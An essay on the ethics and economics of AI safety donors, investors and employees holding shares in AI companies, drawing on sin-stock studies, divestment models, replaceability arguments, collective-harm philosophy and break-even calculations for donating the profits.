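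Health and life insurers have a weaker case for calling their tobacco shares a hedge. In 2009 J. Wesley Boyd and other doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that insurers in the United States, Canada and Britain had nearly $4.5 billion invested in tobacco companies. If more people smoke, an insurer pays out more in claims but earns more from these shares. However, it can also charge smokers higher premiums, and its shareholders get any profit that remains. An AI safety donor who keeps the profits from AI shares is in much the same position.

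### Who disapproves of sin stocks

Niszczota, Białek and Conway found in *Deontological and Utilitarian Responses to Sacrificial Dilemmas Predict Disapproval of Sin Stocks* that people who care about moral rules and people who care about results both disapprove of sin stocks. The second group's disapproval is more surprising, since one might expect them to see little harm in buying a few shares.

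In their first study, 337 Americans rated how morally appropriate it would be to invest in seven sin stocks, including fur and gambling companies, and seven conventional ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sin stocks averaged 3.29 and the conventional ones 6.14. The participants then answered ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, for example, killing a baby would save a village from death in one version but only from hard labour in the other. People who refuse in both versions reject causing harm whatever the result, which the researchers call a deontological tendency. If people refuse only when the benefit is small, their answer depends on the result, and the researchers call this a utilitarian tendency. They scored the two tendencies separately, so a participant could be high or low in both.

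Participants who scored higher on either tendency disapproved more of investing in sin stocks, but not of investing in conventional ones. Those who scored low on both were the most lenient. In a second study, 402 people showed a similar pattern in their willingness to invest in companies that had abandoned a socially responsible policy. A third study, with 558 people, confirmed the earlier results.

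People who attend to consequences object to harmful companies too, which is some evidence against dismissing objections to AI shares as mere squeamishness. But it doesn't show that they are right about the consequences of owning shares. The researchers classed semiconductor makers as conventional stocks. A person who fears AI might consider Nvidia more dangerous than any casino, but most people do not yet see chips the way they see fur or gambling.

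### Comparing AI with tobacco and weapons

Cigarettes do great harm when used as intended, and few benefits make up for it. Norway's ban on certain weapons likewise covers those that violate humanitarian principles "in normal use". But people normally use AI to write code or answer questions, and it may lead to important medical discoveries. A ban on the whole product therefore suits AI badly, and a rule about conduct suits it better because the danger depends heavily on how each company builds and tests its models.

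The coal rule offers another example to follow, since many coal companies also have other businesses. It covers mining and power companies that get at least 30% of their income from coal used for power and heat, and any that mine more than 20 million tonnes of it a year. A limit based on the share of income from AI might miss Google, which still earns a great deal from advertising, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model would cover it.

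The harm from AI is also much less certain than the harm from tobacco, which has killed millions of people. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. No country has used one in war since 1945, yet Norway has long refused to own shares in the companies that make them, so an investor can reasonably object to a product because of what it might do. But the damage a nuclear weapon would do to a city is well understood, while experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control at all. This gives investors more room to differ in good faith.

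Smokers bear most of the risk from cigarettes, and many of them knew about it when they started. The risk of an AI catastrophe, like that of nuclear war, falls on everyone, including shareholders, whereas a tobacco investor can choose not to smoke. This makes it harder to accuse AI shareholders of not caring about the danger. But sharing the risk does not give them the right to impose it on others, just as being in the car does not give a drunk driver the right to endanger pedestrians.

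Some AI shareholders differ from ordinary owners of sin stocks mainly in their purpose. They buy shares to fund AI safety work, whereas few people buy tobacco shares to fund cancer research. The Graver committee thought that purpose could matter. It saw no inconsistency in Norway buying weapons for its own army while refusing to own shares in foreign arms makers, because the weapons were for defence and the shares would be for profit. A critic who pays for Claude but refuses to own Anthropic shares could make a similar argument. So could a donor who buys the shares to fund safety work, since that donor isn't seeking personal profit either. The committee also accepted that a complicit act, judged by its consequences, might be justified if it did enough good.

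### Climate donors and oil shares

In the 2024 EA Forum discussion of a possible crash in AI shares, the commenter who urged AI safety donors to divest compared them to climate donors who invest in oil companies, or animal welfare donors who invest in factory farms. The commenter thought the comparison made holding AI shares sound a bit ridiculous for these donors.

A climate donor who holds oil shares may sound less ridiculous to someone who knows about mission hedging. Brigitte Roth Tran's argument applies to oil as well as AI, since the climate will probably be in more danger if oil companies do better than expected. So the comparison alone does not refute the AI donors. They would have to accept that the climate donor may be acting reasonably too, and many of them would.

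AI shares also differ from oil shares in two important ways. First, burning a barrel of oil adds carbon dioxide to the air however responsible the company that sold it, whereas a careful AI company might make the world safer than it would be without that company. The comparison assumes that no AI company does so. The second difference is the cost of divesting. The original poster thought that giving up AI shares would cost donors far more than selling oil shares, estimating that AI shares might outperform the whole market about tenfold if AI transforms the economy. The commenter replied that the gains might come only months before a catastrophe, too late for anyone to spend them.

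The comparison is strongest on conflicts of interest, the commenter's main concern. An AI safety donor with a fortune in Anthropic shares has a reason to think a pause is unrealistic, just as a climate donor with a fortune in oil shares has a reason to doubt that a carbon tax would work. Another participant suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund or private foundation, so that the donor could not gain personally. The commenter answered that donors would still be biased, because they would like to have a billion dollars to give away. Donors with oil shares would have the same bias, and a donor who has already promised the money to charity may find it harder to notice than simple greed.

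## The reply that abstaining changes little

When an AI safety donor sells Nvidia shares, somebody else buys them and Nvidia carries on as before. Many shareholders treat this as their main defence against the charge of complicity. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If I do not hold this share, someone else will.
2. The company will then have the same money and do the same things.
3. So my holding the share makes nobody worse off.
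4. An act that makes nobody worse off is not wrong.
5. So it is not wrong for me to hold the share.

The first two steps are claims about markets, and they are much more likely to hold for listed shares than for an early funding round. The fourth is a moral claim that many philosophers reject.

### Replaceable engineers and replaceable money

The argument depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. MacAskill (2014) applied the idea to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Suppose Sophie works for a charity and saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

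The same subtraction applies to harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie instead becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to give away much of her salary. If she had turned the job down, another engineer would have taken it, and the company would have emitted at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill compares such cases to Oskar Schindler's, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

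MacAskill limits this argument. If Sophie did more harm than her replacement would have, or the same amount to different people, she would need a much greater good to justify it, and the harm would have to be a side effect, not her aim. MacAskill also refuses to defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard to raise money for charity. Hit men are presumably replaceable too, so replaceability alone cannot make an act permissible.

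Money is easier to replace than an engineer, since one investor's $1,000 buys the same shares as another's. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later warned against using the argument too simply, because people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable (*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, 2015). A gifted researcher who joins an AI company therefore has a weaker case for saying "someone else would have done it" than a person who buys ten of its shares.

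Buying shares can also change where other investors put their money. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that filling one job sets off a chain of replacements, because whoever misses out goes elsewhere. Investors set off similar chains. If a donor takes a $1 million place in an AI company's funding round, the venture capital firm that would have had it still has $1 million and may put it into a rival AI company. The industry would then have more money, even though the first company raised the same amount.

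### Tallinn's version

People often ask Jaan Tallinn why someone who worries about AI invests in it. Tallinn replies that critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would not happen, or not nearly as fast, without the investment, and says that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds". Tallinn thinks venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation, as they funded several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. A critic who pressed Tallinn on this conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

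Economic theory gives this reply some support. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because plenty of other investors will fund it, whereas funding an unprofitable one can allow it to go ahead. The defence is therefore strongest for people who buy investments that many others want, and weakest for someone who backs an AI company out of faith in its mission when ordinary investors have turned it down.

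However, Tallinn suspects that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, they had a reason to prefer Tallinn's money to a venture capitalist's, and Tallinn was not fully replaceable as an investor. Perhaps the money let them be more careful, which would help Tallinn's defence. Or perhaps it helped them win the trust of people who would have kept their distance from an ordinary start-up, which would hurt that defence.

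If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, an investor can also claim less credit for funding the company. Someone who is proud of having funded Anthropic because they believe it makes AI safer cannot also say that the company would have had the money regardless.

### How a refusal reaches the company

Suppose 20 investors each own five of a company's 100 shares, and one of them sells on principle. The other 19 now have to hold about 5.26 shares each. They were content with five, and a bigger stake means a bigger loss if the company fails, so they buy only at a lower price. If rich investors who own none of the shares can also buy, a tiny discount is enough to persuade them to buy, and the price hardly moves.

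A lower share price raises the company's *cost of capital*, the return it has to offer investors. Suppose each share earns $8 a year and the price falls from $100 to $99. Buyers now get 8.08% instead of 8%, and will want at least that much from anything new they fund. A data centre that would earn 8.05% is therefore no longer worth building.

Selling also changes who votes the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen think this usually works against the seller's aims, because people who sell for ethical reasons tend to care more about the company's conduct than the buyers do.

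Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful?*, thinks share prices probably recover within about six months of a divestment campaign, but adds that if nobody invested in fossil fuels, the industry would not exist. Abstaining must therefore start to matter at some point, though nobody knows where that point is.

### Evidence from sin stocks and South Africa

The best evidence that shunning a company can hurt it comes from alcohol, tobacco and gambling. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared the returns on shares in American companies in these industries with those of similar companies between 1965 and 2006. The sin stocks returned 0.26 or 0.29 percentage points a month more, depending on the method. Without tobacco, whose shareholders may have been lucky in court, the gap was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5% a year. The gap was similar in Canada and seven European markets.

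The high returns on sin companies' shares are what one would expect if the shares were too cheap. Relative to measures such as the book value of the companies' assets, they were about 15–20% cheaper than other companies' shares, after allowing for other differences. Institutions such as pension funds and universities seem to have avoided them. Institutions of all kinds held about 23% of sin companies' shares, against 28% for comparable companies, though mutual funds did not hold less. Sin companies also relied more on borrowing, presumably because selling cheap shares is an expensive way to raise money.

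If investors had shunned Anthropic to the same degree, and its shares had sold for 15% less, its IPO would have initially raised about $12 billion less than the $81.3 billion it did. That $12 billion would buy a lot of computing power, but Anthropic would still have raised $69 billion.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from shunning. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute part of it to the risk of lawsuits, and other researchers have questioned whether sin stocks earn more at all after accounting for other factors that affect returns. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* puts more weight on the boycott itself. In its account, investors who don't boycott end up holding more of the boycotted shares than they would like, and want a higher return for doing so.

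The campaign against apartheid had less success with share prices. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested. The economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the effect on American companies with operations in South Africa and found no discernible fall in their valuations. They suggested that the boycott had mostly moved shares from socially responsible investors to "more indifferent investors and countries", according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*

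The study of the South African boycott is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Hong and Kacperczyk note that the companies did little of their business in South Africa, so even a boycott that ended all of it would have cost shareholders little. By contrast, AI is nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. The study also measured share prices, whereas many of the campaigners wanted to shame companies and persuade governments to impose sanctions. A campaign could achieve those aims without lowering share prices.

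### Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate

Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that, at current levels, ethical divestment in the United States raises the cost of capital of the companies it targets by only 0.44 basis points. A company that previously had to offer investors an 8% return would now have to offer 8.0044%, a difference of $44,000 a year on $1 billion of new capital.

Their formula has three inputs: the fraction of investors' money that avoids the targeted companies, the fraction of the market those companies make up, and how closely their returns follow the rest of the market. A simple textbook model, in which everyone weighs risk against return, combines these inputs as follows:

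> Rise in cost of capital ≈ risk premium × (A ÷ (1 − A)) × T × (1 − correlation²)

Here *A* is the fraction of money held by investors who abstain, *T* is the targeted companies' share of the market, and the risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding shares. The model assumes that the targeted companies are about as volatile as the market. Berk and van Binsbergen put *A* at just under 2% and *T* at about a quarter. With a risk premium of 6% and a correlation of 0.93, both chosen here for illustration, the answer is 0.41 basis points, close to their result.

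The last term is the main reason the effect is small. If an oil company's shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, an investor with a diversified portfolio will swap other shares for them at a small discount. The middle term explains why abstaining changes little until nearly everyone does it. When investors with 2% of the money abstain, the others each have to hold only slightly more. When investors with 80% abstain, each remaining investor has to hold five times as much, and the formula gives a rise of about 81 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that ethical investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

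An earlier version of their calculation gave 0.35 basis points, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. It gave 8 basis points when they used a much higher estimate of the number of ethical investors, from a trade group that promotes ethical investing. They thought even 8 basis points was too little to change what companies build.

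They also tested the theory on companies that joined or left the index that the world's largest social index fund follows, and found that share prices barely moved.

These results are hard to reconcile with the sin-stock gap of 2.5% a year, which is more than 500 times as large as 0.44 basis points. Sin stocks are a small part of the market, so the formula would predict almost no effect from shunning them, even if many institutions did so. Either most of the gap has other causes, such as lawsuits, or investors are less willing to swap one share for another than the model assumes. The second explanation has some independent support. According to the inelastic markets hypothesis, a 5% rise in the price of the whole stock market reduces demand for shares by only about 1%, which makes prices much more sensitive to buying and selling than standard models allow. But the hypothesis is mainly about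 money moving between shares and bonds, and less about an investor who sells Nvidia to buy a drug company.

Both views imply that abstaining from AI shares has little effect at present, because hardly anyone does it. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of the market, their shares have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, and 1% of investors' money avoids them. The formula then gives a rise of just under 1 basis point in the companies' cost of capital.

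### When making capital dearer backfires

Even a large increase in a company's cost of capital might not make it behave better. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment blog, the economists Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies, whose emissions per dollar of revenue averaged 257 times those of clean ones, became dirtier when their capital became more expensive. A company short of money may put off replacing an old furnace, for example.

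An AI company short of money might similarly cut back on safety testing before computing power, because computing power brings in customers. If so, abstaining could slightly delay the next model and make it slightly less safe. Nobody has tested this for AI companies.

Davies and Van Wesep argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* (2015) that divestment also undermines itself over time. If it lowers share prices, the people who divest earn less than other investors, so they control a shrinking share of invested money and their effect on prices fades. Davies and Van Wesep also find that, under standard pay schemes, a divestment campaign can even give executives a reason to do more harm.

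These objections apply mainly to selling and walking away. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) treats raising a company's cost of capital as only one way divestment can influence it. An investor can also make buying or selling conditional on how a company behaves. An AI company has no reason to please a fund that will never own its shares, but it has something to gain from letting outsiders test its models if the fund will buy shares in any AI company that does so. The alternative, pushing for change as a shareholder, can be expensive. The investment firm Engine No. 1 spent $30 million to put three climate-friendly directors on Exxon's board, when its whole stake was worth $40 million.

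### Christiano's case for selling a little

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Analyzing divestment* (2019) that divestment can be a cost-effective way to shrink a harmful company, especially at first.

The reasoning compares the effect of selling with its cost. An investor who has chosen the most profitable mix of shares is almost indifferent between keeping and moving the last dollar in each of them, since otherwise they would have moved it. Selling a little therefore costs almost nothing, while each dollar sold affects the company's share price at least as much as any later dollar would. Suppose an investor who sells all their AI shares loses $1,000 a year in expected return, after allowing for risk, and that the cost grows with the square of the amount sold. Selling the first 10% then has a tenth of the effect of selling everything but costs only $10 a year, a hundredth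 as much.

This is compatible with Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate, because a tiny effect can still be worth having if it costs even less. Christiano also suggests that funds that buy some shares and bet against others could make divestment easier and more effective.

Critics of this analysis reply that the cost of selling rises quickly as more shares are sold. Selling the last 10% in the example costs $190, and a donor might do more good by keeping the shares and donating the $190. They also point out that a company with plenty of cash can ignore its share price for years, though Anthropic is not in that position. It is also uncertain whether the effect is good or bad, because anyone who believes that Anthropic makes AI safer should not want its capital to cost more.

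### Two ways to spend $1 million

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the type of purchase matters.

| Purchase of $1 million | Assumption | Extra capital for the company |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in a funding round | 95% chance that another investor would have filled the place | $50,000 |
| New shares in a funding round | 50% chance of the same | $500,000 |
| Listed shares | 1% passes through to the company by way of a higher price | $10,000 |
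| Listed shares | 0.1% passes through | $1,000 |

If the first and third rows are about right, investing in the funding round helps the company five times as much as buying shares on the stock exchange, even though someone else would very likely take the investor's place in the round. If other investors are hesitating, as in the second row, it helps 50 times as much.

The displaced investor can matter more than either. In the first row, there is a 95% chance that another investor still has $1 million to spend. If that investor would put 30% of it into other AI companies, the purchase adds an expected $285,000 to them, on top of the $50,000. A donor who wants to slow down AI as a whole has then added an expected $335,000 to the industry. If the displaced investor would instead put all the money into something unrelated to AI, such as farmland, the purchase adds only the $50,000.

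IPO buyers fall between the two. Anthropic had plenty of them, so anyone who dropped out was easy to replace. But strong demand also raised the price, and each order contributed a tiny part of the increase. At $83, the shares brought in about $4.9 billion more than they would have at $78, the top of the range Anthropic first marketed.

### What a young company needs besides money

The table includes only money, which is the easiest contribution to replace. Another venture capitalist could have supplied the same $1 million, but not the good reputation that a well-known funder of AI safety gives a company trying to hire its first employees.

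Suppose one such investor's endorsement has a 10% chance of bringing in an excellent researcher a year early. In expectation, that extra year of work could easily be worth more than $50,000 to a young AI company. Once the company has thousands of staff and is in the news every day, recruits learn nothing from one more name on its list of shareholders.

The defence therefore gets stronger as a company grows. A saver who buys Anthropic shares in December 2026 can rely on it almost completely. For an AI safety donor who joined the first round, it still holds for the money, which others could have supplied, but it is much weaker for the donor's name, which the company could not easily have replaced because there were very few such donors.

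### From no difference to no wrong

Even if the first three steps of the argument are right and holding the share makes nobody worse off, it does not follow that holding it is permissible. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if making no difference were a complete excuse, neither would have done anything wrong.

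Jonathan Glover made a similar point in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit could steal one person's lunch, but instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers still lose all their food. Glover concluded that we have to count even harms too small to notice. Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act in the set does.

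In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan offered a way to avoid talking about sets. In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25th sale. Most customers have no effect, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, and nobody knows which customer it will be. Each purchase therefore adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

An AI company's spending might work the same way. Suppose it builds another data centre for every $10 billion it raises. An extra $50,000 almost certainly makes no difference, but it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing the company to build another one. On average, it still pays for $50,000 worth of data centre.

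Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. A supermarket throws away unsold meat, and its suppliers expect sales to fluctuate, so the chance that one customer triggers a change can be far lower than Kagan's arithmetic implies. Anthropic has slack too, since it can draw on its cash, borrow or delay a payment, and $50,000 is less than the rounding error in its budget. The expected effect could be close to zero if the company is known to be far from any threshold, but Kagan's average is a reasonable guess if nobody knows where the thresholds are.

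Julia Nefsky doubts that there is always a threshold. If someone takes a villager's beans one at a time, there may be no single bean whose loss turns the villager from satisfied to hungry. Nefsky argues that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. They help if, when they act, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A voter helps a candidate to win, unless the result is already certain. By the same test, someone who invested in a company's first funding round when the round could still have failed helped to found the company. Someone who bought one share of a heavily oversubscribed offering would have a better claim not to have helped with anything.

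### When a small effect is still large

Saying that abstaining changes little can also mislead, because a small part of an enormous harm may still be serious. A critic in an online argument about support for AI companies made a rough estimate, assuming a one-in-eight chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, which is 1 billion expected deaths, and total investment in AI of $2 trillion. That works out to one expected death for every $2,000 that reaches the developers. At that rate, the $50,000 in the table would cause 25 expected deaths, and the $10,000 would cause five.

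An opponent in the same argument replied that when one investor funds a company, it raises less from others. That is true, but the $50,000 figure already allows for it. The critic also thought that a company with one backer finds the next more easily, which would raise the figure.

A better objection is that extra money mostly makes AI arrive sooner. If the industry spends $2 trillion a year, $50,000 pays for less than one second of its work. If a catastrophe with a one-in-eight chance of happening comes that much earlier, the expected loss is about 25 years of life, spread over everyone on Earth, instead of 25 whole lives. The true loss is higher if people needed that time to make AI safe, and lower if the company is more careful than its rivals. An investor who accepts the one-in-eight estimate can fairly call the effect of their $1 million uncertain, but not too small to consider.

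### Judging policies instead of single acts

Tallinn calls one criticism of the investment in Anthropic fair "from the FDT perspective". Under functional decision theory (FDT), roughly, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Another investor would replace one who refuses, but if all the investors who worry about AI refused, there might be too few replacements.

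Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 such investors each consider putting $1 million into a new AI company, and each has a 95% chance of being replaced if they stay away. Judged one at a time, each adds $50,000 on average, or $1 million in total. But if all 20 stay away, other investors may wonder what they know and replace only 60% of the money. In that case, the 20 together would have added $8 million.

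Tallinn had mentioned Wei Dai's refusal to invest as an example of this way of thinking. Dai, who proposed a related theory called updateless decision theory, denied thinking this way and relies mostly on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory. Dai thinks nobody yet knows how to apply these decision theories to people. Dai's best guess was that people's choices have very little of the correlation these theories require, because people differ in how they feel about risk, how much they want to give away and what they believe about AI. One person's decision might settle the choices of only a tiny group, perhaps just copies of that person in other universes.

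Tallinn replied that "FDT" (functional decision theory) was loose shorthand for thinking about policies and how they would apply to similar people, and that Tallinn and Dai were plausibly similar enough. Another participant objected that if an investor refuses only because of FDT, the refusal is no evidence of what investors who have never heard of it will do, and they will go on investing as before.

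Dai is probably right about the decision theory, but the criticism does not depend on it. People can affect each other's choices in ordinary ways, by talking, copying and keeping to agreements. Few investors worried about AI in 2021, and several of them knew each other. Tallinn invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety, and remarks that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, do the same in practice. Tallinn also talked to other people in the field before investing. These investors could have agreed not to fund another AI company, or to all insist on the same conditions. One critic thinks they should have coordinated to stop the company from getting started, but accepts that this would have alienated its founders and lost the investors any influence over them.

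Ordinary savers have no such opportunity, since a teacher with an index fund cannot contact all the other savers who fear AI. Even if those savers owned 1% of the market between them and all sold, the formula suggests that the companies' cost of capital would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most. Judging policies instead of single acts therefore weakens Tallinn's defence considerably, but barely affects the teacher's.

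## The reply that the profits pay for reducing the risk

An investor who adds to the danger from AI may still reduce it overall by giving the profits to safety work. Jaan Tallinn, who invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety, points out that a larger fortune allows larger grants. He also gives the mission hedger's reason, that the grants matter more if AI progresses quickly.

Someone who gives this reply can admit that the investment does some harm. But they have to show that the donations do more good than the investment does harm, and that a net benefit is enough to justify investing.

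### The break-even condition

Investing lowers the total risk if:

> extra profit × share donated × risk removed per safety dollar > capital added × risk created per company dollar

The *extra profit* is what the donor earns beyond what another investment would have paid. If $1 million of AI shares grows to $6 million, and the same money in other shares would have grown to $2 million, the extra profit is $4 million. The *capital added* is money the company would not have had without the donor's investment. If the donor invests $1 million in a popular funding round, the capital added might be only $50,000, because another investor would very probably have taken the donor's place.

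Suppose the donor gives half of the extra $4 million to safety work. That $2 million is 40 times the $50,000 of added capital. The donation exactly offsets the added risk if a dollar does 40 times as much harm in the company as it undoes in safety work, and lowers the overall risk if the ratio is smaller. If nobody would have invested in the donor's place, the whole $1 million is added capital, and the donation offsets the added risk at a ratio of only 2.

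The table gives the break-even ratio for different donations. The middle column is for the case where the investor whom the donor displaced puts some of the money into other AI companies.

| Share of the $4 million donated | $50,000 added | $335,000 added | $1 million added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| 80% | 64 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 80 | 11.9 | 4 |

Nobody has measured the real ratio, but people have guessed at both of its terms. The critic's assumptions of a one-in-eight chance of extinction and $2 trillion of investment imply that each $1 billion adds about 0.006 percentage points of risk. According to a guess in a 2026 online forecast, another $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits would do as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. If both guesses are right, a dollar given to safety nonprofits undoes about 24 times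 the harm done by a dollar invested in an AI company, and every investment in the table passes easily.

But the first figure is an average over the whole industry. Money that helps start a new company, adding a competitor to the race, could do far more harm than the average dollar. If it did 100 times as much harm, the true ratio would be slightly over 4. A donor whose whole $1 million was added capital would then increase the risk even after giving away all the extra profit.

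The investment may also do good, or the donation may do harm. If Amodei is right that Anthropic makes AI safer overall, its investors don't need to donate anything to justify funding it. As for harm, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helped developers control their models, but arguably also sped up the whole field. Tallinn says that grant evaluators often discuss whether a project would do more harm than good.

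### What avoiding AI shares would cost

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that AI shares might do ten times as well as the whole market. If AI transforms the economy and AI companies grow from 5% of a stock market index to 50%, their shares rise tenfold relative to the market, while all other shares fall from 95% of the index to 50%. A donor who held the index would make over 90% less than an investor in AI shares, and one who held no AI shares would make about 95% less.

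These figures apply only if AI transforms the economy. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, and AI shares otherwise do half as well as the index, then on average they would do 2.4 times as well as the index, which is still a lot to give up. The estimate also assumes that all the growth comes from companies already in the index. When a new AI company lists, as Anthropic did in November, AI makes up more of the market without making earlier holders of AI shares any richer.

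Todd thought the market was underpricing AI and had about half of a personal share portfolio in AI companies, especially chip makers. A donor who doubts the market is wrong should expect much less extra profit. Another analysis, posted on the EA Forum, covered only whether AI shares work as a hedge, not whether they are underpriced. It found that, on most assumptions, a donor would do better with a well-diversified portfolio. Across American industries between 1973 and 2013, growth in an industry's revenue had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the returns on its shares, so AI could advance quickly without making shareholders in AI companies rich.

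Todd was "pretty worried" that owning AI shares might bias safety advocates and make them less credible. Though still uneasy, Todd did not think that, on balance, these drawbacks justified having a tenth as much money if AI transforms the economy. That comparison assumes that ten times as much money is ten times as useful, which is doubtful for AI safety donors.

### From the profit to a useful grant

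A donor's profits don't reduce risk until someone spends them well. The founders of Anthropic can revoke their pledges, and even sincere donors change their minds. One commenter on the EA Forum thought it very hard to stay generous while becoming rich, and knew of surprisingly few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall. This is only an impression, but it suggests that a pledge should be valued less than a completed donation.

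Binding pledges count for more, and some Anthropic employees have made them. According to one employee, the company's matching scheme covers up to half of an early employee's shares and up to a quarter of a later employee's. An early employee with $4 million in shares who pledges half of them brings charities $8 million, because Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged.

However, much of this money will go to other causes. The 2026 forecast includes a guess that Anthropic's founders will spend only about 17% of their holdings on good AI safety work, although they have pledged 80% to charity. A donor who gave 17% of the extra profit in the first example would break even at a ratio of 13.6 if easily replaced, and at 0.68 if not.

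The people who choose the grants may also choose badly. A critic of the forecast thought the most valuable use of the money was campaigning for a pause in AI development, but did not expect Anthropic's biggest shareholders to fund that, because they are too optimistic about managing without a pause. This is a serious problem for the founders' version of the reply, because if they were wrong to think that building powerful AI was wise, they may well make the same mistake when deciding what would make it safer.

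Timing could matter even more. Tallinn admits that being unable to sell investments is a big constraint on giving, and that investing in start-ups to pay for grants "does not work too well" if transformative AI arrives very soon. One of the grant programmes Tallinn funds gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, though those totals exclude about half of Tallinn's donations. Lockups also stop most holders of Anthropic shares from selling until the spring.

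The last dollar a cause receives usually does less good than the first. In the 2026 forecast, donors would give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion that year, and funding such groups until superintelligence arrives would take only about $7 billion in today's money. The forecaster expected more than $100 billion to become available. Donors could spend much of the rest on computing power for safety research, but the forecaster tentatively guessed that this would reduce the risk by only 0.04 points per $1 billion, about a quarter of what nonprofits could do with extra money now.

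Many AI safety donors own the same kinds of shares, which weakens the case for mission hedging. If AI companies boom, these donors all get rich together, and each one's donation makes less difference. Suppose a charity expects $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year, once new donors can sell their shares. An extra $100,000 would raise its budget by 9% this year but by only 1% next year.

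These losses multiply together. Suppose a donor intends to give $2 million, has an 80% chance of going through with it, and would give half of it to AI safety. If there is a 75% chance that the money arrives in time, and each dollar then does half as much good as it would today, the intended gift is worth $300,000 of safety work today. The break-even ratio falls from 40 to 6 for an easily replaced investor, and from 2 to 0.3 for one nobody would have replaced.

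### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted shares

Holly Elmore accused Joe Carlsmith of selling out by joining Anthropic, where Carlsmith went to help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith puts the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. A commenter asked why Carlsmith was still comfortable taking Anthropic shares, which might lose much of their value if Carlsmith's own work showed that a model was unsafe.

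Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If Anthropic dropped out of the race for safety reasons, its employees could lose a lot of money, and its leaders have both the most shares and the most say. But Carlsmith also wanted to be able to donate the money. He guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic's staff had not all refused shares, depending on how much the staff give and to whom. He also weighed personal reasons, such as financial security, the freedom to change jobs, and perhaps raising children. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if that came to seem right.

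Carlsmith is keeping part of the money, so the share donated in the formula must be less than 100%. But the calculation is quite different for an employee than for an investor. Anthropic gets Carlsmith's work whether or not Carlsmith takes the shares, and turning them down would leave the company slightly richer. If someone has already decided to work there, accepting the shares adds no capital. Whether to take the job is a separate decision, and Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though with less confidence than Carlsmith would have liked.

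The main drawback of accepting the shares is bias. Another Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for expensive safety measures, and that friends and status influenced them much more. A reader rightly replied that people do not notice everything that sways them. Even a small bias could do a lot of harm in someone who helps decide whether a model is safe to release. 80,000 Hours also warns of "golden handcuffs", because generous pay keeps some people in AI companies after they think they should leave.

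Anthropic could remove most of this conflict by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, which they could still donate. Carlsmith raised this option and contrasted it with expecting safety staff to turn down shares and get nothing in return. Under the second option, safety jobs would pay far less than other jobs at the company, and good researchers who care about money might choose to make models more powerful instead.

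### Offsetting a risk

Even if the donations remove more risk than the investment adds, investing might still be wrong. *Offsetting* means making up for a harm or risk one adds by preventing at least as much in another way. For example, people who fly sometimes pay for tree planting to make up for their emissions. Barry and Cullity (2021) argued that pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk can sometimes make the whole course of conduct permissible.

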